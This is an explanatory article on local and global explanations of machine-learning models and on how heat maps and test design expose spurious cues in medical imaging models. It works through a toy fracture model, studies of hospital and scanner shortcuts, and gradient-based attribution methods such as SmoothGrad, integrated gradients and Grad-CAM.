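# Local and Global Explanations of Machine-Learning Decisions, and Their Use in Finding Spurious Cues

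## Explaining one decision and explaining a whole model

In machine learning, a *local explanation* is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. A *global explanation* is an account of how a model behaves over all the inputs its developers mean it to handle. A patient who asks why a program flagged her X-ray wants a local explanation, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the program wants a global one.

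Developers use both local and global explanations to look for models that reach correct answers using irrelevant evidence. MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* describes a model that correctly labels a skin lesion as cancerous, but relies on an unrelated mark that often appears in photographs of cancerous tissue. The model could miss cancer in a clinic whose photographs lack the mark. Test results won't reveal this problem if the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, as they usually do.

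### How a classifier reaches an answer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as "fracture" and "no fracture", using a decision rule learned from data rather than written by hand. In *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal describe the usual procedure for building a model that predicts whether a patient will soon die of pneumonia. The developer collects past cases with known outcomes and chooses the *features*, the properties of the input that the model can use, such as the patient's age or the presence of a cough. (In an image, every pixel is a feature.) She splits the cases into a training set and a test set, then picks a family of mathematical functions, such as decision trees or neural networks, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Training is a search for parameter values that keep errors on the training set low.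 She uses the test set only at the end, so performance on it gives an independent estimate of how the model will do on new cases.

Many classifiers first compute a *score*, which rises as the features count more strongly towards a class, and then convert it to a probability. A common conversion is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which turns a score of 0 into 0.5. Developers often summarise performance with the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1.0 means the model ranks every positive case above every negative one.

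In a simple enough model, a person can read the parameters directly. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. The model multiplies each feature by its own parameter and adds the results, so a much larger parameter for age means that age counts for more in the prediction, provided the features are on comparable scales. Measuring age in months instead of years would divide its parameter by 12 without changing the predictions. A parameter also depends on which other features the model includes. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

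A deep neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and they don't each correspond to one feature in this way. Most of them multiply numbers that earlier parameters have already mixed together from many pixels, and later parameters mix the results again. A person can't learn anything about fractures from knowing that one parameter equals 0.037. Rudner and Toner think "black box", a common name for such a model, is not quite right, because researchers understand the arithmetic and can look up every number. Researchers have trouble connecting those numbers to anything they care about, such as why the model mistook a cat for a dog.

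### A fracture model with two features

Suppose a model checks X-ray films for fractures using just two features. *B* is 1 if the film shows a visible break and 0 otherwise. *M* is 1 if a marker, such as a printed letter, appears outside the body. The model computes

score = −2 + 4*B* + 3*M*

and flags every film with a probability above 0.5, which is to say a score above 0.

The marker doesn't affect whether the bone is broken, but the model might have learned to use it because technicians at the hospital that supplied the training films tended to add one when they already suspected a fracture. A feature like this, which is correlated with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, is a *spurious cue*. A decision rule that relies on one is a *shortcut*, or a "Clever Hans strategy", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.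 The technicians' suspicion is a *confounder*, a variable linked to both the input and the outcome. Another would be a scanner that the hospital keeps for its sickest patients. Real fracture detectors have also learned shortcuts.

To explain the score of a single film, the developer needs a *baseline*, a reference input for measuring contributions. A film with no break and no marker can serve as the baseline. It scores −2, and each feature's contribution is the amount it adds to that score.

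| Film | Contribution of the break | Contribution of the marker | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A: break, no marker | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Patient B: marker, no break | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Break and marker | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

A *feature attribution* is a local explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution, as each row here does. Patient A's looks fine, since only the break contributed, as it should. Patient B has no fracture, but the model flags her, and her attribution traces the flag entirely to the marker. Without the marker, her film would have scored −2 and not been flagged.

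Now take the model as a whole. If breaks appear in 30% of films and markers in 10%, the average contribution of the break is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and that of the marker is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. This ranking looks healthy. The feature that ought to matter most comes out on top, by a factor of four. The AUC looks healthier still: every film with a break scores at least 2 and every film without one scores at most 1, so the AUC is a perfect 1.0, and patient B gets her false alarm all the same. (Raising the threshold to a probability of 0.8 would spare her, but the marker would still add 3 to the score of every film it appears on.)

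The average is misleading because it multiplies how often a feature comes into play by how much it matters when it does. The marker rarely comes into play, but when it does, it matters nearly as much as a break. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found the same effect in a real model, trained on 79 features from 14,407 people to predict the risk of death. Some medical test results had low global importance but dominated the prediction for particular individuals.

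Local explanations also have a weakness, since they may not reveal a spurious cue unless someone examines a film that contains it. Nine films in ten carry no marker, and their attributions show no sign of trouble. A developer who checks ten films at random has about a 35% chance of never seeing a marker. The attributions also depend on the baseline. Measured against the average film, which scores −0.5, patient A's break contributes 2.8 and the absence of a marker contributes −0.3, which faintly suggests that markers affect the score.

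A real film has no feature called *M*, only pixels, so the attribution for an image is usually a *heat map* (or *saliency map*), which shows each pixel's contribution as colour over the picture. On patient B's film, the colour should appear on the marker. A marker covers many pixels and can appear anywhere in the frame, so some methods instead test a whole *concept*, which is a property people can name, such as stripes or a hospital tag.

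The contributions in the table are exact because the model just adds two terms. For a neural network, researchers have to work them out indirectly, from the network's gradients or by hiding parts of the image, and the resulting map can look sensible without matching what the network computes. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. The US standards institute, NIST (2021), includes it among four principles for explainable AI; another is that individual users can understand the explanation. A developer who suspects that the model relies on the marker can also test this with a *matched test set*, whose cases are chosen so that the marker no longer predicts a fracture.

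### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers distinguished explaining one decision from explaining a whole model before the current terms were settled. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) objected that most existing methods took an "ensemble view", ranking features for the whole dataset at once, and that opposite local effects could cancel out in it. In one example, they used a classic dataset of iris flowers to train a classifier to separate the species *versicolor* from *setosa* and *virginica*, then computed which features drove each decision. *Setosa* flowers differed from *versicolor* because their petals were smaller, and *virginica* flowers because theirs were larger. Averaging those two effects with their signs can make petal size seem much less important than it is for any single flower.

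Three papers then set out the distinction in roughly its current form. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguished trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. They noted that features can matter globally without mattering in a given case, and vice versa. Their method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near a single input. Lipton warned the same year that a saliency map is "a local explanation only", because the map may look very different after one pixel changes, whereas the weights of a linear model hold for every input.

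Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, linked global and local interpretability to different purposes. Global interpretability means knowing the general patterns, such as the key features that govern how galaxies form, and people may need it for scientific understanding or for detecting bias. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of one loan application, and suits people who need a justification. They offered this as a hypothesis for others to test, and the fracture model is a reason not to apply it too strictly, because the global ranking hides that model's bias.

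### Who asks which question

Weld and Bansal observe that a person whose mortgage application was turned down probably has different concerns from the developer debugging the model. The applicant wants to know why she was refused, and a list of the factors that usually matter may omit the one that decided her case. *On the Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey covering language models, lists customers and physicians as users of local explanations for this reason, and business decision-makers and scientists as users of global ones. Developers may want local explanations when they investigate an odd failure and global ones when they try to improve a component.

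An auditor needs both kinds of explanation. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that regulators may need either interpretable models or explanations of specific decisions to check that a system meets its requirements. A regulator who asks whether a lender's model treats applicants fairly needs to understand the whole model, but the evidence may well be a single complaint. The ISO/IEC technical specification on explainability (2025) accordingly covers both local and global techniques.

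### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

The fracture model's formula shows the whole model. Anyone who reads "+ 3*M*" can tell that the marker matters, without an attribution or an average. Lipton calls this property transparency and distinguishes it from *post hoc* explanation, which extracts information from a model after training and may leave its inner workings obscure. Heat maps and LIME are post hoc. The distinction between transparency and post hoc explanation is separate from the one between local and global explanation. A readable formula is a global explanation that also yields a local one for any input, and post hoc methods can target either a single decision or the whole model.

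Readability depends on a model's size as well as its type. Lipton argues that a linear model with a huge number of features, or a very deep decision tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Weld and Bansal propose that a model is interpretable to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models for important decisions instead of relying on post hoc explanations. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are. An explanation can also reproduce the model's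 outputs using different features. For example, if the emergency department put a marker on all its films and no other department used markers, an explanation that cited the department instead of the marker would predict the fracture model's output perfectly but misdescribe what the model computes.

The argument is strongest against simplified stand-ins for a whole model. It has less force against a local attribution, which doesn't try to replace the model: patient B's row in the table is incomplete, but nothing in it is false. (Whether attributions for real networks are that accurate is another matter.)

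Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She reports that on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to interpret the results led to larger gains because the team could correct its data. Weld and Bansal agree that developers should strongly consider readable models for problems with a moderate number of meaningful features. But they find that existing readable models do not perform nearly as well as neural networks on text, audio, images and video, where features can number in the millions. Rudin replies that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. X-ray films are among these harder kinds of data, which is why so much of the work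 on medical shortcuts relies on post hoc methods.

### Between one case and all cases

Local and global explanations are two ends of a range. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) makes this precise by defining an explanation as a simple model *T* that closely approximates the original model *f* on some region of inputs. For a global explanation, the region is every input relevant to the task. For a local explanation of an input *x*\*, it is every input within a distance *r* of *x*\*. Only the region differs, so increasing *r* gradually turns a local explanation into a global one. However, a complicated *f* gets harder to approximate with a simple *T* as the region grows.

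Some explanations cover a subgroup of cases, which falls between explaining one decision and explaining a whole model. *ReasonX* (2026) describes research on "group explanations", which cover sub-populations of similar cases that receive the same prediction and share similar explanations. The fracture model shows why this can help. Among films with a marker, the marker's average contribution is 3. If breaks are as common in this group as elsewhere, the break's average contribution is still 1.2, so the marker ranks above the break instead of below it.

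A developer who knows to set aside the films with markers has already guessed the problem. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) form the groups without such a guess. Their example is a model that uses features 1 and 2 when a sixth feature is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. A global ranking puts all four together, though no single prediction uses more than two of them in its sum. Their method leaves out each feature in turn, trains a new model on the rest, and records how much worse the prediction gets for each case. It then clusters cases with similar losses and gives each case its cluster's average as an explanation.

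## Shortcuts found in fracture detectors and other medical models

The training procedure does not favour medical evidence over other evidence that predicts equally well. A network that works from pixels can use far more cues than the two-feature fracture model. Many of these cues are easier to learn than a hairline crack, such as a printed letter that looks nearly the same on every film.

Test X-rays from the same collection as the training X-rays contain the same cues, so a shortcut works as well in testing as in training.

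Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much a shortcut can contribute to a model's measured performance. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of films showed it, and from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. On the pooled test films, a rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film has an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn film with pneumonia ranks above a randomly drawn film without it, with ties counted as half. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia films and NIH about 80% of the others, so the rule ranks the pair correctly in roughly 73% of draws and ties in another 25%, when both films come from the same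 hospital.

The network trained on both hospitals' films scored 0.931 on the pooled test films. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone, 0.733 on NIH films alone, and 0.815 on films from a hospital network in Indiana. Much of the pooled score therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

To confirm this, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. A network trained with the same rate at both hospitals had an AUC of 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. A second network, trained with a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, had an AUC of 0.899 on new films from the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The second network was therefore far better on the ordinary test, which uses new films from the training hospitals, but probably worse in Indiana, where the estimates are rough because only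 39 films showed pneumonia.

### A hip-fracture model that recognised the scanner

An overlapping team, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, then studied hip fractures in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). They trained models to detect fractures in 17,587 X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 572 showed a fracture. They also trained models to predict 19 other variables from the same images. Five described the patient, such as age or a recent fall, and 14 concerned the hospital's handling of the case, such as the scanner, the department and the technician. All 20 models did better than guessing. The one that predicted the scanner's model had an AUC of 1.00. The one that predicted whether a doctor had marked the order "priority" had an AUC of 0.79, about the same as the fracture model's 0.78.

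Hospital variables can stand in for a diagnosis because doctors who suspect a fracture handle the patient differently. These variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve the prediction.

This did not yet prove that the fracture model relied on such facts, so the team built several small test sets to find out. Each had the same 207 fracture films and about as many fracture-free films. From one set to the next, the team chose fracture-free films that resembled the fracture cases in more respects.

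| How the fracture-free films were chosen | AUC of the fracture model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With all the variables matched, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). It had been predicting fractures from patient characteristics and details of hospital care. Most earlier studies that used matching went no further than age and sex, which would not have revealed this.

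Badgeley and colleagues exposed the fault by changing which films went into the test set rather than by using heat maps, so their result doesn't locate the cue. What identified the scanner could have been text in a corner, the contrast of the whole image or something no radiologist would notice.

The model was also unusually prone to shortcuts. The team shrank each film to 299 by 299 pixels, which can erase a fine fracture, and ran it through a network pre-trained on everyday photographs. They then compressed the network's output to ten numbers per film, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. A classifier with those inputs was unlikely to learn what a fracture looks like. The team wanted to compare many models quickly, not build a good one. So the study shows that a model can reach a respectable AUC without detecting fractures, but it provides little evidence of how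 often commercial products do so.

A shortcut that helps predict fractures can still cause errors when a doctor combines the model's score with what she already knows. If the score partly reflects a recent fall, and she raises her own estimate because the patient fell, she counts the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats the score and the patient's details as independent evidence. The simulated doctor reached an AUC of 0.84, a small but statistically significant drop from the 0.86 of a model that used the image and the details together.

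### The Adelaide model

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matched test on a stronger hip-fracture model, which Gale and colleagues had built at the University of Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. The Adelaide system finds the hip joint and crops the film to it, which removes most of what lies outside the body, and keeps the cropped image at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It was also trained on at least twice as many films, and a much larger share of them showed fractures. Any of these differences might explain the result. The test was also easier to pass because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on.

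The Adelaide group later audited the model themselves. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues first compared it with five radiologists on 400 films, half of which showed fractures (*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, 2022). The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. On 81 films from Stanford, the model's AUC was still 0.980.

At Stanford, however, the model's sensitivity, the share of fractures it flags, was only 75.0%, down from 95.5% in Adelaide. It missed 10 of the 40 fractures because their films scored below the same threshold of 0.62. The AUC barely changed because it depends only on how the model ranks films, and fracture films at Stanford still scored higher than the others. The team had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to get sensitivity back above 95%. A hospital that installed the model because of its AUC and kept the original threshold would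 have had a poor fracture detector.

A radiologist then reviewed all ten errors the model made on the 400 Adelaide films and found that abnormal bones recurred among them. The team went back through the films and found six with Paget's disease or a severely deformed femoral head. The model misread half of these, compared with 2.5% of films overall. Six films are too few to establish an error rate, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues present the finding as something to investigate further. The model also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would be unlikely to overlook.

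The radiologist also examined heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's gradients. The maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the femoral neck, part of Shenton's line, a curve that radiologists check for breaks. They almost never highlighted the outer edge, even where a fracture had plainly broken it. In the displaced fracture that the model missed, the outer edge was broken, but the fragments happened to line up so that the inner curve looked intact. Perhaps the model treats an intact inner curve as a sign of a healthy hip. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution that a single error is weak evidence and that such heat maps have known failings.

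If their guess is right, the model relies too heavily on the inner curve, which is valid evidence and not a spurious cue. Matching patients by scanner and department would not reveal this fault.

Ordinary test sets also miss faults because they contain too few difficult cases. Raisuddin, Vaattovaara and colleagues (2021), in *Critical evaluation of deep neural networks for wrist fracture detection*, built a detector with an AUC of 0.99 on a general set of wrist films. Its AUC was 0.84 on 105 wrists that had needed a CT scan to settle the diagnosis. Some drop is natural, since doctors had also found these cases hard, but these are the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

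### Text, tokens and corners

There is little direct evidence of a fracture detector responding to something printed beside the body. The closest case is in *Interpretable Multi-Label Classification for Tibiofibula Fracture 2D CT Images* (2024), in which Han, Jeong and colleagues trained a network to identify the type of fracture in 2,494 CT images of the lower leg. The images carried background text such as the date and the image size. For one image, the network identified both fracture types correctly, with confidence above 0.99, but the heat maps highlighted regions with no fracture. The team concluded that text might mislead the network and removed it from every image.

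That is one image, and Han and colleagues didn't measure how removing the text changed the network's accuracy. They also didn't show that the text varied with the type of fracture, which it must do to be a useful cue. It plausibly could have, because the data set had about 15 images per patient and the team shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test sets. If images of the same leg ended up in both, a date could be enough to identify the patient and hence the fracture.

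They also used heat maps to choose their final model. They chose a version with an accuracy score of 0.957 over the one with the best score (0.967) because its maps highlighted the fractures more consistently. That choice was sensible only if the maps accurately showed what the models relied on.

The evidence from chest films is much better. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital a film came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH films. Their heat maps showed especially strong contributions from the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal token to indicate left or right. But the network didn't need the token. When the team divided each NIH film into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The heat maps describe only the hospital network, so they don't prove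 that the pneumonia network used the token. The experiment with unequal pneumonia rates is the evidence that the pneumonia network somehow used a film's hospital to make its predictions.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) went further by testing the cues that its maps suggested. Early in the pandemic, several groups had trained COVID-19 detectors on positive films from one source and negative films from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way, using 408 positive films collected largely from scientific publications and 112,120 negative films from NIH. The networks did well on held-back films but lost half of their predictive performance on films from hospitals in Spain.

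The models' heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. On one positive film, the most intense colour was in the bottom corners.

The team then swapped the left-right markers between a positive film and a negative one. The negative film's score rose by 13.85, enough to take a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%, and the positive film's score fell by 5.63. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative film's score more. In another test, they moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the film, where they usually appeared in the positive films, and the score rose by 6.57. These results come from single films, but changing the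 image and measuring the effect gives much stronger evidence of a shortcut than highlighted areas on a heat map.

Testing at a new hospital exposed these networks' shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it won't expose every shortcut, because a cue that is irrelevant to the disease can still help a model at other hospitals. Their networks could detect whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, even on films from new hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube may do well at every hospital that uses chest tubes but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

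It isn't clear that the flawed COVID-19 detectors harmed anyone. Imaging Technology News reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent" because most doctors relied on laboratory tests.

Later work suggests that chest-film models still rely on much more than the lungs. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise five conditions in a large Spanish collection of chest films. For all five, the networks did better on films with the lungs blacked out than on films showing only the lungs. This is less worrying for an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, which can both show outside the lungs' outline, than for pneumonia. Networks trained with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out still detected pneumonia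 with an AUC of at least 0.74, whereas a simple model using birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays reached 0.60. By contrast, networks trained to detect glaucoma in eye photographs were close to guessing when the optic disc was removed, as they should be.

### Models that recognise the machine

The scanners at Mount Sinai came from four manufacturers, which may explain why a network could distinguish them. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* that networks can also distinguish machines of the same model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off, which reveals blood and its oxygen content. The team used calf images of 295 people, taken with two machines. About half had peripheral artery disease, which restricts blood flow to the legs.

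Each machine left traces in its images. One had broken sensors that caused streaks and electrical noise that formed rings. After the team corrected for these faults, images from the two machines looked much more alike, but a network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 when given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image.

That is harmless if each machine scans the same mix of patients. Bender and colleagues varied the mix by selecting training images to set the correlation between machine and disease. In a balanced data set, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the people scanned on one machine are ill, compared with 25% on the other. A network trained with that imbalance did well on test images with the same or a stronger imbalance, but its AUC dropped steadily as the imbalance weakened or reversed. When the correlation was perfect, the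 network relied on the machine alone. Some bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, or roughly 62% against 38%, which could easily arise when two clinics each contribute a machine and their own patients.

Networks were prone to this shortcut partly because the disease was hard to detect. They identified the machine perfectly but detected the disease with an AUC of only about 0.77. The two machines were different versions of the same model, so some of the difference between them may come from the version rather than the individual machine.

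### Cues that people can and can't see

The cues in these studies differ in how easily a person could spot them, which affects how much a heat map can help.

Some cues are visible and local, such as a metal token, a printed letter, an arrow or a chest tube. If a heat map highlights one of these, the developer can identify the object and test whether the model relies on it by moving or removing it, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

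Other cues are visible but spread across the whole image. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's films were stored with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and a network could tell them from inpatient films with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast differed between the positive and negative films in COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 data set. A person can see such differences when comparing films side by side. But because they affect the lungs as well as the rest of the image, a heat map could highlight only the lungs, and probably reassure a doctor, while the network was responding to their sharpness.

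Finally, some cues are invisible to people, such as whatever identified the photoacoustic machine from a few millimetres of corrected image. Heat maps still helped in this case. As Bender and colleagues strengthened the correlation between machine and disease, the colour on their Grad-CAM maps, averaged over the test set, moved from the central tissue towards areas above the skin, where there is no tissue to diagnose. At the strongest correlation, it formed an arc. The team could interpret the arc because they already knew the shape of the machines' noise from studying it.

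## Computing a heat map from the network's gradients

The colours on a heat map, such as those forming the arc that Bender and colleagues found above the skin in their photoacoustic images, are calculated from the network's internal numbers. Most of these calculations use a gradient.

For one film and one output, such as the score for "fracture", the gradient lists a slope for each pixel. A pixel's slope is the change in the score divided by the change in that pixel's brightness, when the pixel is brightened very slightly and the others are left alone. Training already uses backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find how the error depends on each parameter. Running it with the parameters fixed, and continuing back to the image, gives every pixel's slope in one backward pass, so the pixels don't have to be adjusted one at a time.

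In the two-feature fracture model, the slopes are 4 for the break and 3 for the marker on every film. Patient A's film has no marker, but the marker's slope is still 3, because a slope measures how the output would change if the feature changed. Multiplying each feature's slope by its value gives its contribution, which is 4 × 1 = 4 for the break and 3 × 0 = 0 for the marker. Developers call this *gradient times input*. It is exact here because the slopes never change. In a neural network, they differ from film to film, even between films that look identical.

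### The plain gradient map

Baehrens and colleagues had already used gradients to explain individual decisions when Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to large image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They computed the gradient of a class's score with respect to the image's pixels, took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest value across each pixel's three colour channels. They reasoned that a network behaves roughly like a linear model close to a given image, and that the gradient gives that model's weights.

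The map takes one backward pass to compute, but it usually looks speckled, with bright pixels scattered across the picture. To find out why, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved gradually between two images that a person couldn't tell apart and tracked the slopes at a single pixel. The slopes changed sharply, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly. Image networks typically contain many ReLUs, units that compute max(0, *z*), whose slope jumps between 0 and 1 as *z* crosses zero. An image's gradient therefore depends partly on which side of zero *z* falls in each of thousands of ReLUs.

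SmoothGrad averages the speckle away. The developer makes *n* copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map *M* for every copy and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*n*) × [*M*(*x* + noise₁) + … + *M*(*x* + noiseₙ)]

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye and acknowledged that the original speckle might accurately reflect what the network does.

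A smoother map also describes a slightly different model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that averaging the signed slopes gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose score for each image is the average of the original network's scores for noisy copies of that image. If the developer drops the signs before averaging, the result isn't the gradient of any such blurred network. On an X-ray, noise of 20% could hide a faint fracture line, and the map would then mostly describe films on which the line is barely visible. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some of the noisy copies also have pixel values outside the valid range, which adds noise to the map.

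### When the slope is zero

Suppose a network computes

*f* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

where *x*₁ is 1 if the film shows a break and *x*₂ is 1 if it shows a marker. With neither, *f* is 0. With either one, *f* is 1, and adding the other can't raise it any further.

When a film has both features, the term 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ equals −1, so the maximum is 0, and it stays 0 if either feature changes slightly. Both slopes are therefore zero, and the gradient map is blank even though the network uses only these two features. This is called *saturation*, and it can hide a spurious cue on the films where the cue appears.

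The example comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which points out that removing one feature at a time doesn't help either, since *f* is still 1 with only the break or only the marker. SmoothGrad also doesn't help, because the noise would have to lower *x*₁ + *x*₂ by more than 1 before any slope appeared, and at a noise level of 20% that happens in about one noisy copy in 5,000.

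### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting slopes along the whole route from a baseline to the input. For an input *x* and a baseline *x*′, the integrated gradient of feature *i* is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The fraction α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the film), and the integral is feature *i*'s average slope along the straight line between them. The formula multiplies that average by the difference in that feature between the film and the baseline.

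In the example, with a baseline of (0, 0), both features equal α at fraction α of the route, so *f* = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2α). This rises until α reaches one half and then stays flat. The slope with respect to each feature is therefore 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second, an average of 0.5. Each feature moved by 1, so its attribution is 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, which equals the change in output from *f*(0, 0) = 0 to *f*(1, 1) = 1.

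This property, *completeness*, holds for any network that is smooth enough, because adding up the slopes along a route gives the total rise. It also lets developers check the arithmetic. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at evenly spaced steps. With 20 steps in the example, each feature gets 0.45 and the total is 0.9, which is 10% short. With 50 steps the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advised developers to add steps if the total wasn't that close.

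Passing the check doesn't prove that the split between features is right. If the route turned on the break first and then the marker, the break would get the full 1 and the marker 0, and the total would still be correct. The straight line has the advantage of giving interchangeable features equal credit. Averaging over every order of turning features on, which leads to Shapley values, has the same advantage.

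The method can expose spurious cues. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, they found that the network used the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### What a black baseline hides

The formula's first term, *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, is zero for any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, no matter how much the network relies on that pixel being black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) demonstrates this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the map leaves out the black parts of the animal. The article also gives a medical example in which the baseline is all zeros. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but its attribution would be 0.

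On X-rays, a fracture often appears as a dark line through bright bone, so the pixels inside the line get little credit. Markers are usually bright, but on films with inverted colours, like those from Mount Sinai's emergency department, a marker would be black and could vanish from the map.

Changing the colour of the baseline only changes which pixels the heat map misses. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternatives. Using a blurred copy of the image gives more weight to pixels that differ from their neighbours, such as those at edges. Random noise will match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many random baselines removes most of the effect of these matches, but the developer still has to choose which distribution to draw the baselines from.

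Black baselines remain common in medical work. *MvBody* (2025), which predicts caesarean sections from 3D body scans and medical data, uses black images and rows of zeros as baselines. Zeros are easier to defend if the developer has rescaled the data so that zero means "average". *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that a baseline with a neutral score isn't necessarily a sensible picture of a patient without the disease. It recommends a realistic image that closely resembles the patient's own but shows no evidence of the disease.

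For an X-ray of a fractured hip, the baseline would be an image of the same hip unbroken. This comparison is natural for a doctor, but it can hide the shortcuts a developer is looking for. If a marker appears in both images, the method gives it no credit. A developer who suspects that the network relies on a marker therefore needs at least one baseline without it.

### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

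*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoids noisy pixel gradients by stopping the backward pass before it reaches the image. It was designed for *convolutional* networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly a pattern appears at each location. Later layers have coarser grids but respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, so Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer.

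The developer runs the film through the network and stores that layer's feature maps, *A*¹, *A*² and so on. She then computes the slope of the class score *y* with respect to every cell of every map, and averages the slopes over each map's *Z* cells to get one weight per map:

*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏ(cell)

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero:

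heat(cell) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ × *A*ᵏ(cell))

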